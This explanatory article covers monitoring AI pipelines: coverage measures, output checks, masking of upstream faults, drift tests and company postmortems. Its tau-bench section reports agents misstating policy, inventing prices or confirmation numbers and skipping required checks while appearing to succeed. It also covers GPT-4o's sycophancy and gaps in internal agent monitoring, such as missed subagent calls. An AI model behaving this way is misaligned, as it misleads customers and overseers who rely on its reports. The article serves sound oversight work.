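# Monitoring an AI system at chosen checkpoints or across its whole pipeline: coverage, cost and blind spots

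## What an AI pipeline is and what it means to cover it

A deployed AI system takes in data, prepares it, passes it to one or more models, often lets those models operate other software, and delivers a result to a person or another program. The system's AI pipeline includes every stage that contributes to the result, from training data and live data to the final output and its use. Monitoring means collecting evidence from the system while it runs and judging whether it still works as intended. An operator can monitor the whole pipeline or only a few chosen points, most often the final output.

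The measures engineers used to monitor software before machine learning still apply to AI systems: whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. But they leave out a great deal, including whether the system's decisions are correct. A credit model can answer every request in a tenth of a second and still refuse loans to the wrong people. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as silent failure, in which a system makes wrong decisions without crashing or logging an error.

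*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the field's common terminology "nascent". It defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system that is in at least partial working operation, and sorts it into six categories by purpose: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. These categories describe what to measure, but a monitoring plan must also specify where in the system to measure it, and a map of the pipeline is more useful for that.

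### Five layers, and training behind them

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divide a running system into five layers.

The preprocessing layer covers everything done to data before it reaches a model, including ingestion, validation, joining tables and conversion to the model's input format. Monitors at this layer check whether records are complete, up to date and correctly formatted, and whether live data have drifted from the training data. Errors here can go unnoticed and enter a model that is itself working correctly.

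The inference layer is the path from a prepared input to a model's output, including the choice of model version. For a model that predicts a number or a category, the usual concerns are accuracy and calibration; for one that generates text, they are correctness, relevance, faithfulness to the source material and safety. Naveed and colleagues also place retrieval in this layer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages from a document store and supplies them to the model along with the request. The review recommends scoring retrieval and generation separately, because a single score for the answer cannot show whether the search missed the right passage, returned an irrelevant one, or returned a good one that the model misused.

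A pipeline has an agentic layer only if a model plans several steps and calls tools, such as a database or a payment service. Monitoring this layer means evaluating the whole sequence of steps, because an agent can reach a correct final answer through an unsafe action or after a loop of pointless calls.

Serving infrastructure consists of the computing, storage, networking and platform services that host the system. The application and business layer is the workflow in which people or programs use the output. An operator finds out at this layer whether a measurable change matters to anyone. A recommendation model can stay accurate on stored test data while its users grow less satisfied.

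The review concerns systems in operation, so training is not one of the five stages, but it affects all of them. Mislabelled examples, or a group of customers missing from the training data, affect every run from the first live request onwards. Live monitoring can check training only indirectly, mainly by comparing current inputs and outputs with a stored snapshot of the training data. If the snapshot contains the fault, the comparison will not expose it.

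### The claims assistant

An entirely invented example makes the layers easier to understand. An insurer runs a claims assistant that processes 10,000 cases a day in five stages.

| Stage | What happens there | Layer | A fault that could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document intake | Software turns claim forms and invoices into structured fields | Preprocessing | An invoice for €1,200 enters the system as €12,000 |
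| Retrieval of policy text | A search component fetches the clauses that apply to the customer's contract | Inference | The search returns last year's version of the policy |
| Model calls | A language model compares the claim with the clauses and proposes a decision | Inference | The model overlooks an exclusion |
| Tool calls to the payment system | The assistant issues payment instructions | Agentic | The same payment goes out twice |
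| Final letter | The customer receives the decision and the reasons for it | Application and business | The letter names a different sum from the one paid |

The stages and layers do not match one for one. Two stages share the inference layer, and serving infrastructure has no row of its own because it supports all five stages. An overloaded server can cut off a document halfway through intake or cause a search to time out. An insurer that counts only the five rows can claim to monitor every stage without monitoring the servers.

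### Monitors, checkpoints and traces

A monitor applies a rule to a signal and acts when the rule is met. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a simple one from Microsoft's cloud, which marks a service as unhealthy and opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of the service's calls fail over 60 minutes. Other monitors use statistical tests, trained classifiers, or a second language model that grades the first.

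Writers disagree on whether a monitor may also intervene. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses the word only for systems that observe, not for those that can block an action. Naveed and colleagues treat monitoring as a process of six steps (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond) and count automatically blocking an output as a response. The wider usage is more practical because the same classifier can raise an alert or stop a payment, depending on how an engineer connects it. But the narrower usage preserves a real distinction, because an alert that arrives after the money has left doesn't protect in the same way as a block.

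A checkpoint is a chosen point in the pipeline where a monitor observes a signal and judges it. (Here the word doesn't mean a saved copy of a model's weights, as it often does in machine learning.) An output check is a checkpoint at the very end, where the monitor gets only the final result, with or without the user's request. An upstream fault arises at an earlier stage than the one where somebody notices it, or could. The €12,000 invoice is an upstream fault if the customer who opens the letter is the first to notice it. Sometimes no one notices a fault because of masking, which is when a later stage hides or absorbs the error and the output looks normal.

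A false alarm is a flag on a case where nothing was wrong. A trace is the linked record of one run, with the inputs and outputs of each step. For one claim, it would hold the scanned invoice, the extracted fields, the clauses the search returned, the model's proposal, the payment instruction and the letter, all under one case number. An operator can store millions of traces without anyone reviewing them.

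### Three measures of coverage

When people say that monitoring "covers" a system, they may mean any of three quantities. Stage coverage is the share of the pipeline's stages that at least one monitor observes. Traffic coverage is the share of runs or actions that at least one monitor observes. Detection coverage is the share of real failures that the monitors flag.

Suppose the insurer installs one output check, which reads all 10,000 letters every day. Traffic coverage is 100%, and stage coverage is 20% because the check covers one of the five stages. Now suppose that document intake misreads the amount on 100 claims a day. The resulting letters are fluent and polite, and the check has no access to the original invoices, so it flags only the four whose amounts look absurd. Detection coverage for this fault is 4%. If the check also flags 150 correct letters, staff must review 154 flags,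 of which fewer than 3% are real misreadings.

The insurer might instead pick 100 cases a day at random and have experts examine each one from invoice to letter. Stage coverage rises to 100% and traffic coverage falls to 1%. Even if the experts recognise every misread invoice put in front of them, they can expect to meet only one of the day's 100. For a random sample the relation is simple:

detection coverage = traffic coverage × share of the failures in the checked traffic that the check flags

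The output check scores 1.00 × 0.04 and the expert review 0.01 × 1.00, so each leaves at least 96 misread invoices a day unflagged. The experts would come across this type of error within days and could then have the intake software fixed, but the output check would keep passing any misreading that yields a plausible sum. A blind spot is a class of failure that no monitor in place can flag, however long it runs.

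*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work within AI companies, similarly treats the coverage and accuracy of a company's internal monitors as separate things to assess. It cites OpenAI's figure that monitoring misses less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal agents. That is very high traffic coverage, but it doesn't show how many of the failures in that traffic the monitor would flag.

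An agent that takes many actions is likely to hit even a small gap in monitoring. *The Two Boundaries* calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the pathways through which a system can act, the probability that at least one of *n* independent actions falls in the gap is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but an unobserved action isn't necessarily harmful, and the assumption of independence rarely fits because real gaps tend to cluster. According to the trade news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI's uncovered traffic is mainly in bespoke or local setups. In a pilot assessment reported in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts) and did not cover traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding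 tool. When gaps cluster like this, most runs are fully monitored and a few are not monitored at all. A traffic coverage percentage is therefore of little use unless the operator also knows which traffic is unmonitored.

Detection coverage is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a count of all real failures, including those nobody noticed. Incident records give a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors therefore caught about 62% of known incidents, which probably overstates their coverage because failures that nobody reported never entered the database. They also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Part of the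 difference arose because 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The data also stop in early 2024 and come from one company. Even so, it was often users who reported invalid model outputs, the type of failure that measures of speed and uptime are least suited to catch.

### What operators monitor in practice

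Naveed and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of current practice, a multivocal review, which combines academic papers with grey literature such as preprints, company blogs and product pages. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google, and found 7,186 results in total. They kept 60 after removing duplicates and screening titles, abstracts and full texts, then added 34 by checking the works those sources cited and the works that cited them. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are grey literature, including 39 websites of monitoring tools.

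The inference layer receives the most attention in the 94 sources, followed in order by preprocessing, the application and business layer, the agentic layer, and serving infrastructure. No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four.

Only generative systems have an agentic layer, so the 44 of the 94 sources that don't deal with generative AI could not have covered all five layers. The count for infrastructure may also be low partly because the search required a machine-learning term in the title, which would have excluded much of the writing on general-purpose server monitoring, a long-established field. Neither point explains why none of the 50 sources on generative AI covers all five layers.

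A much smaller study using a different method found a similar focus on the model. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, and listed what their teams systematically record. Summary measures of the model's predictions came up in six of the seven sessions, measures of the inputs served to the model in five, and measures of the source tables behind those inputs in two. Seven sessions are too few to support an estimate for the industry, and four of them involved teams at an early stage of monitoring, but the teams were describing real incidents and daily work rather than a product's features.

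There is even less evidence that the monitoring works. Of the 94 sources in the review, 78 present an approach or a tool. Of those, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Of the 45 with no formal evaluation, 42 are grey literature, which tends to give figures for scale instead. The vendor Superwise, for example, reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but this figure doesn't show how well the product detects problems. Naveed and colleagues did not grade their sources for quality or verify the vendors' claims, and they left out sources whose terms of use restrict research. Their layer counts are therefore best read as a record of what papers and vendors describe, which may differ from what a given operator has switched on.

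The review also found little guidance for an operator deciding how to monitor a system. Nineteen sources identify the trade-offs of monitoring as a problem, and nine offer some help with it, mostly general process guidance. The review lists how to select signals on a limited budget and how much production traffic to check as open problems. The insurer has to decide which stages of the claims assistant to watch, how many of the 10,000 daily cases to check, and what kind of check to use.

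## Checking outputs: what it catches and how upstream faults get past it

The insurer would naturally start by checking the letter. A misread invoice or an outdated clause harms a customer only when it changes a decision or a payment, and both appear in the letter. In principle, one check on each of the 10,000 letters can catch any fault that matters to customers, wherever in the pipeline it arose.

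### The case for checking outputs

Engineers who run large online services reached a similar view long before they had language models to monitor. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping such services running), distinguishes symptoms from causes. A symptom is what is broken, such as slow responses, and a cause is why it is broken, such as an overloaded processor or a damaged network cable. The chapter advises engineers to put much more effort into catching symptoms than causes, and to worry only about causes that are definite and imminent.

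Ewaschuk explains why in *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the essay behind that chapter. Users don't care whether a database server is down, only whether their queries fail. Queries can also fail because of a broken network connection, a shortage of processing power or something nobody has thought of, so the team needs an alert on failed queries in any case. A second alert on the server adds another rule to tune and will sometimes go off needlessly, for instance when an engineer retires an old server.

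Likewise, a check on the claims assistant's letters can catch faults in intake or retrieval that nobody listed in advance. It also keeps working when the pipeline changes. Few teams at Google maintain elaborate rules about which component depends on which, because engineers there are constantly rebuilding the infrastructure. If the insurer replaces its search component, it may have to rebuild its checks on retrieval, but the check on letters can stay as it is. An output check also works if the insurer rents its language model from an outside provider, because the insurer always receives the text, even if it has no access to the model's internal states.

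The rule applies only to pages, though, which are alerts that interrupt a person at once. Engineers who get too many pages start to ignore them. In its monitoring overall, Google makes heavy use of white-box monitoring, which reads logs and other internal signals, and modest use of black-box monitoring, which tests what a user would see. White-box monitoring can reveal failures that automatic retries hide from users.

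Ewaschuk lists exceptions even for pages. If a service normally fails on 0.01% of requests, an event that breaks another 0.001% won't stand out in the overall failure rate, so the team should alert on the event itself. A measurement at the very end of the system may also combine features that need different standards, such as browsing a shop and validating a credit card. And some symptoms appear too late to help, such as those that start only once storage has run out.

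AI systems can also fail silently, since a wrong letter can look exactly like a right one. Google counts wrong content delivered with a success code as an error too, and notes that only end-to-end tests can detect it. This is the main kind of failure for the claims assistant, so the output check has to test whether the content is right, and its result will sometimes be wrong.

### From a fault to a flag

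In the early 1990s, software testers worked out why a fault can exist for a long time without anyone seeing a wrong output. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller set out three conditions that must hold in sequence for a fault to produce a wrong output. An input must cause the faulty code to run, the code must leave a wrong value in the program's data, and that value must affect an output. If later steps cancel the wrong value, the fault stays hidden.

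Their method, called PIE (propagation, infection and execution), estimates the probability of each condition by experiment. For execution, a tester runs the program on random inputs and counts how many reach a given line of code. For infection, the tester alters the line and counts how often the data change. If 345 of 1,000 executions produce different data, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, the tester pauses the program just after the line, overwrites one value with a random one and lets the program continue. If the output changes in three of ten trials, the estimate is 0.3.

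For a monitor to catch a fault, someone or something must also recognise the wrong output as wrong. This step can fail even in ordinary software testing. *Ripples of a Mutation*, a 2024 study of more than 43,000 small artificial faults over 1.1 million test runs, found that wrong values often spread through a program once they appeared, but the tests didn't always fail when this happened. A significant portion of the missed faults had left wrong values that testers could have observed.

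The claims assistant shows how the losses add up, using invented numbers. Suppose the intake software mishandles invoices with several pages, which make up 5% of cases. In 40% of these, it mistakes the subtotal at the foot of the first page for the total. The mistake changes the letter for 30% of the misread invoices. For the rest, the letter stays the same because the policy pays a fixed sum, the true amount and the subtotal both exceed the policy's limit, or the claim fails on other grounds. The output check catches 40% of the changed letters, those where the wrong sum conflicts with another figure in the same letter.

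| Step | Share of the cases that reached this step | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant processes a claim | | 10,000 |
| The faulty code runs | 5% | 500 |
| It records a wrong amount | 40% | 200 |
| The wrong amount changes the letter | 30% | 60 |
| The output check recognises the error | 40% | 24 |

The chance that a randomly chosen claim ends in a justified flag for this fault is the product of the four shares:

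0.05 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.0024, or 24 cases in 10,000

The percentages can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each is a share of the cases that got through the previous step. But the insurer has to measure each share on those cases. If it tested the output check by planting absurd sums in otherwise correct letters, the check might catch 90% of them. That figure couldn't be used in the multiplication, because the errors that get past intake and the policy rules are mostly plausible ones.

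The share of failures the check catches depends on what counts as a failure. It flags 40% of the wrong letters but only 12% of the cases with a wrong amount on file. The other 36 wrong letters a day reach customers unflagged, and another 140 cases have a wrong amount on file that doesn't appear in any letter.

When a fault repeats every day, the insurer doesn't need to catch every case. All 200 errors have one cause, so an engineer who traces a single flag back to intake can repair it. How long 24 cases a day take to stand out depends on how many false alarms surround them. If a fault occurs only once, on a single large claim, the output check has a 12% chance of catching it.

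### Masking as lost information

The 140 unchanged letters are an example of masking, and no improvement to the output check would expose them. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a few lines of code. A faulty program multiplies a number by 3 instead of adding 2 to it. A later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4.

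If the input is 4, the correct program computes 6 and the faulty one computes 12. Dividing by 4 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, so a test of the output reveals the fault. If the input is 5, the programs compute 7 and 15, which both leave a remainder of 3, so the faulty program's output is correct even though its intermediate value was wrong. A check just before the division would have caught the error in both cases.

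Taking a remainder destroys information. Information theory measures the loss with conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about one quantity once another is known. Suppose the number before the division is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15. Identifying it takes four bits of information, since 2⁴ = 16. The remainder has four possible values, so it supplies two bits and leaves two bits of uncertainty. Each remainder could have come from four different numbers. If a fault replaces the correct number with another from the range at random, three of the 15 wrong numbers give the same remainder as the right one, so the error doesn't show in the output 20% of the time.

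In *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014) tested this idea on 30 programs with 7,140,000 test cases. On average, masking affected one test in ten. Two of their five measures based on conditional entropy had a rank correlation of nearly 0.95 with how often masking happened, so ranking the programs by information loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by masking. The researchers had full information about both quantities, which an operator of a live system does not have.

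Voas and Miller use a cruder measure that needs less information. They divide the number of possible inputs to a component by the number of possible outputs, and expect more hidden faults where this ratio is high. The ratio ignores how often each input occurs. Clark and Hierons (2011) proposed an alternative from information theory, called Squeeziness. They found that it correlated strongly with the likelihood of collisions, in which two different internal states lead to the same output, and that this correlation held as the number of possible inputs grew. The ratio's correlation was weaker and did not hold in the same way.

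Many stages of an AI pipeline reduce a large amount of data to a small result. If the claims assistant delivered only "approve" or "refuse", its output could carry at most one bit. Identifying a claimed amount that is equally likely to be any of 1,024 sums takes ten bits, so at least nine would be lost before the output check. A letter that states reasons and sums retains more information.

Voas and Miller advise designers to let a component return more of its internal data, so that faults are more likely to show. The insurer could easily do this by printing in every letter the amount it read from the invoice and the version of the policy it applied. A customer could then check the letter against the invoice and notice the misread subtotal, even where a policy limit leaves the payment unchanged.

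It is much less clear how often masking happens in practice than how it works. Jahangirova and colleagues found that estimates from earlier studies ranged from 7.4% to 78%. Most of those studies used artificial faults, and the highest figure came from 12 real faults in a single program. In their own experiments, they examined 386 real faults from six Java projects, comparing the data inside the faulty and repaired versions as they ran. When they tested small units of code in isolation, they found practically no masking of real faults and a rate of 3.7% for artificial ones. When they fed whole JavaScript files to a complete program, the rate for 132 real faults was 11.4%. They conclude that testers should check intermediate steps when they test whole systems.

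That conclusion fits the claims assistant, but the percentages may not apply to it. All 132 faults in the whole-system test came from one program, a tool that shortens JavaScript code. It always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could compare a faulty run with a correct one line by line. A language model may word its answer differently on every run. It may also correct an amount that looks like a typing error given the rest of the claim, whereas conventional software would have passed the fault on. The 70% masking rate in the invented example is within the range of published estimates, but an insurer would have to measure its own rate.

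### Fluent letters and small groups

An output check can still miss a fault that changes the output. Suppose the search component returns last year's policy, and the model's letter quotes a clause from it correctly and draws the right conclusion. A check for contradictions, unclear wording or unsupported reasoning will find none, because the letter's only defect is that the clause no longer applies.

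*Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) lists other faults of this kind, including input data that arrive late, changes in data format that silently break later steps, and requests that go to the wrong version of a model. Vardhan writes that misrouting rarely shows up in tests on stored data. The article is an opinion piece without figures, and it bases its claim that most failures originate outside the model on incident analyses that it doesn't identify. Its narrower point, that a model can work exactly as designed and still deliver a wrong result, doesn't depend on statistics.

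Averages hide other faults. Google describes a web service that answers in 100 milliseconds on average, while 1% of its requests take five seconds. The same happens with correctness. If 97% of the insurer's letters are normally right, the 60 extra wrong letters a day lower the figure to about 96.4%, a change that ordinary variation could easily hide. But among the 200 claims with a misread invoice, 30% get a wrong letter. A separate score for claims with several pages would make the problem obvious, but the insurer would have little reason to group claims by invoice length before it knew of the fault.

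### Correct results from a faulty procedure

An agent might refund the right sum without confirming the customer's identity, or cite a rule that doesn't exist while making a valid booking. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion* and aim to measure how often it occurs.

The researchers tested three models from 2025 on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent receives a written policy and can use tools to look up and change records. Each model attempted each task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Tau-bench mainly checks whether the task ends in the right state, for example with the right booking in the database, so its score resembles the result of an output check.

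GPT-5 then read each full transcript, together with the policy and the expected solution, and judged it on six criteria. Four concerned integrity: whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. The other two were whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A run passed only if it met all six.

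| Model and setting | Successes according to tau-bench | Successes without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

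Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes therefore involved a hidden violation. The stricter standard also changed the ranking in the shop, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on completed tasks but ranked below it once violations counted. Even GPT-5 completed only 24% of the shop tasks in all four attempts without a violation, compared with 58% under tau-bench's own rule.

The judge was a language model, so these figures depend on its reliability. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of its assessments by hand and agreed with 89.3% of them. They also read all 131 airline cases that it had classed as corrupt successes and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Wrongly flagged cases therefore probably don't account for most of the result. The checks are weaker evidence about violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and scored best, and the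 manual checks don't rule out that it judged them more leniently than other models' runs.

The benchmark had faults too. Some task definitions left out legitimate solutions, and some scoring rules contradicted each other. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to act, and tau-bench occasionally recorded a success by accident. Cao and colleagues say such cases were few. The all-or-nothing standard probably affects the headline numbers more, because it treats a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden refund.

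A good output check would catch some of these violations. In the airline tasks, false statements about the policy made up between 26% and 48% of each model's violations. A check on the final booking could not catch these, but one that compared the agent's messages with the policy could catch many of them. Mistral-Large-3 also invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. Detecting those inventions requires the data the agent received from its tools, which an output check doesn't have.

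### Three failures in production

Companies rarely publish details of the faults their monitoring missed, but Anthropic has done so twice and OpenAI once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that serves its Claude models.

The first bug appeared on August 5, 2025, and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users were affected more than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

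Another bug, which Anthropic introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. An output check can easily recognise this fault once somebody knows to look for it, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The remaining bug is a real case of masking. Claude generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software selects from the most likely ones. The software found those tokens with a fast approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results in certain configurations. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a different problem, and the workaround happened to hide this fault too. When engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause,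 the older fault began to affect answers.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the problem. Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a degraded system could still complete a test task. The evaluations were noisy. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which made the combined effect look random. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only when the complaints persisted into late August.

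Something similar happened the following spring, this time in the software around the model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Claude Code users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which the company judged worth the gain in speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. In this case the output measures had detected the loss, and the mistake was the decision to accept it.

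The other two changes are better evidence of faults that get past output measures. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual components, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change kept the bug from appearing in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find the cause.

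In the investigation, Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty code change to review, along with the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor did not. This was only one bug, and the company already knew there was something to find. Still, inspecting the code could have revealed this bug, which tests of the tool's behaviour had missed.

On April 16, Anthropic also added an instruction to keep Claude's answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. As in 2025, each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

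OpenAI's case differs because its fault lay in training and affected answers so widely that users noticed within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

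OpenAI believes that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Before the launch, the new version did well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it launched the model based on the positive results.

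This fault appeared unmasked in the text, but the output measures failed at recognition, the last of the four steps. The user trial was also a poor safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the trial was likely to reward the same tendency that training had strengthened. The scale made this more serious, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

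All three accounts come from the companies responsible and cover only failures visible enough for users to complain, so they can't show what share of upstream faults goes unnoticed. Much of the testing they describe took place on stored tasks or before release, and a continuous check on live answers might have done better. Anthropic reached that conclusion in 2025 and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

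### What better output measures can recover

An advocate of output checks can reply that these companies used poor ones. The insurer could give its check the customer's original documents along with the letter, and score different groups of claims separately. It could also look at later complaints, reopened claims, corrected payments and auditors' findings, since these don't depend on whether a letter looks plausible.

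The production cases partly support this reply. Users noticed problems that the companies' own tests had missed, and Anthropic says the 2026 repairs were possible because users sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. In the invented example, customers whose invoices the intake software misread would be paid too little, and they have the invoice and a reason to complain. If half of the 36 customers who received an unflagged wrong letter complained, the insurer would learn of 42 of the 60 wrong letters instead of 24.

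Such reports arrive late, and some errors are hard to reverse: a complaint can recover an underpayment but can't undo a missed deadline for surgery. The people who report errors are also a biased sample. A customer who receives €12,000 for a €1,200 invoice has little reason to report it. Someone whose claim the assistant refuses under last year's policy may trust the letter and never learn that the current policy would have covered it. Refused claims often have no later outcome to measure. When people judge an answer by how it makes them feel, as in OpenAI's trial, more feedback can strengthen a wrong conclusion.

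The insurer can reduce these gaps by auditing a sample of letters against the original documents. But no output check can find a fault that leaves the output unchanged. Even a check that caught every wrong letter would flag only 60 of the 200 cases with a misread invoice, or 30%. Checking only the result would also miss an agent that reaches the right result by a forbidden method.

The other 140 cases cost customers nothing at the time, but the wrong amounts remain on file, and the insurer may use them to set next year's premiums. If the insurer raises its policy limits, some of these amounts will begin to change payments even without a new fault, and the problem will seem to date from that decision. To find it earlier, the insurer needs a check that compares the extracted amount with the invoice before the policy limit hides the difference.

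## Checking data, retrieval and serving infrastructure

A check at intake can find the misread invoices because the software there has both the scanned document and the amount it recorded. The insurer can put similar checks on the search component, the servers and the data behind the model. Each check needs a standard to compare against, such as a rule, an earlier batch of data or a case with a known answer, and any error in that standard carries over to the check.

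### Rules for valid, complete and current data

A data schema lists the rules that the data must satisfy. In Google's guide to monitoring machine-learning pipelines, for example, user ratings must lie between 1 and 5, and a category must come from a fixed list. The insurer's schema might require a positive amount, a known currency and a treatment date no later than the invoice date.

A €1,200 invoice that enters the system as €12,000 passes all of these rules. Rules that compare fields are stricter. Requiring the line items to add up to the recorded total, for example, catches the extra zero. It also catches a first-page subtotal recorded as the total, if the software reads the items on every page. If the software stops after the first page, the items add up to the subtotal and the error goes unnoticed. The insurer then needs another rule, such as requiring at least one item from every scanned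 page.

Completeness is the share of values that aren't missing. A fixed minimum soon becomes outdated, so *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a moving range, set at the average of the past seven days plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations. Suppose an average of 97% of an insurer's claims had a policy number over the past week, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the insurer allows three standard deviations, it gets an alert on any day below 95.8%.

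Freshness is the time since the data last changed. Google recommends also tracking the model's age at every stage of the pipeline, so that engineers notice stalled updates. But a recent timestamp doesn't prove that all the data arrived. A team interviewed by Leest and colleagues had a table that failed to refresh, which left a second table built on it missing part of its data. The second table could still have carried the current date, so a freshness check works better with a row count.

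The insurer should check that each retrieved policy clause was valid on the date of treatment. This catches clauses from last year's policy that had expired by then. A clause's age is the wrong measure, because a clause from five years ago may still apply.

### Comparing live data with earlier data

Live data can satisfy every rule and still differ from the data the model was trained on. Google calls this training-serving skew and distinguishes two types. In schema skew, the format or distribution of the raw data differs between training and live use. In feature skew, the training and live code process the same raw data differently. An insurer's training code might count a customer's claims over the past 12 months, while its live code counts them since January. Both produce plausible whole numbers. The insurer can find the mismatch by running the same customers through both versions and counting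 how often the results differ.

Drift tests compare whole distributions instead of single records. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts a reference sample and the live data into the same bands and calculates the share of cases in each band. Then:

PSI = sum over all bands of (live share − reference share) × ln(live share ÷ reference share)

Identical distributions score zero. A common alarm threshold is 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) describes as the industry standard.

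The index can miss a fault like the invented one at intake, which records the wrong amount for 200 of the day's 10,000 claims. Suppose all 200 belong in the highest of three bands, but the wrong amounts put them in the middle one.

| Amount on file | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €500 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| €500 to €2,000 | 30% | 32% | 0.0013 |
| Over €2,000 | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
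| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0034 |

The result is about a sixtieth of the threshold, so the insurer gets no alarm. If the reference shares for the 500 claims with several pages are 10%, 30% and 60%, the fault changes them to 10%, 70% and 20%, which gives a PSI of 0.78 for that group. The insurer would therefore catch the fault if it tested those claims separately.

Even then, the test works only if the fault began after the insurer collected the reference sample. The line-item rule doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each invoice with itself.

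### Scoring the search separately from the answer

Scoring retrieval and generation separately, as Naveed and colleagues advise, requires a set of test cases. Suppose the insurer's experts take 200 past claims (again an invented number) and mark every clause needed to decide each one. The insurer runs the claims through the assistant and records, for each one, whether the search returned all the marked clauses and whether the letter was right.

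| Search result | Letter right | Letter wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed clauses returned | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| At least one needed clause missing | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

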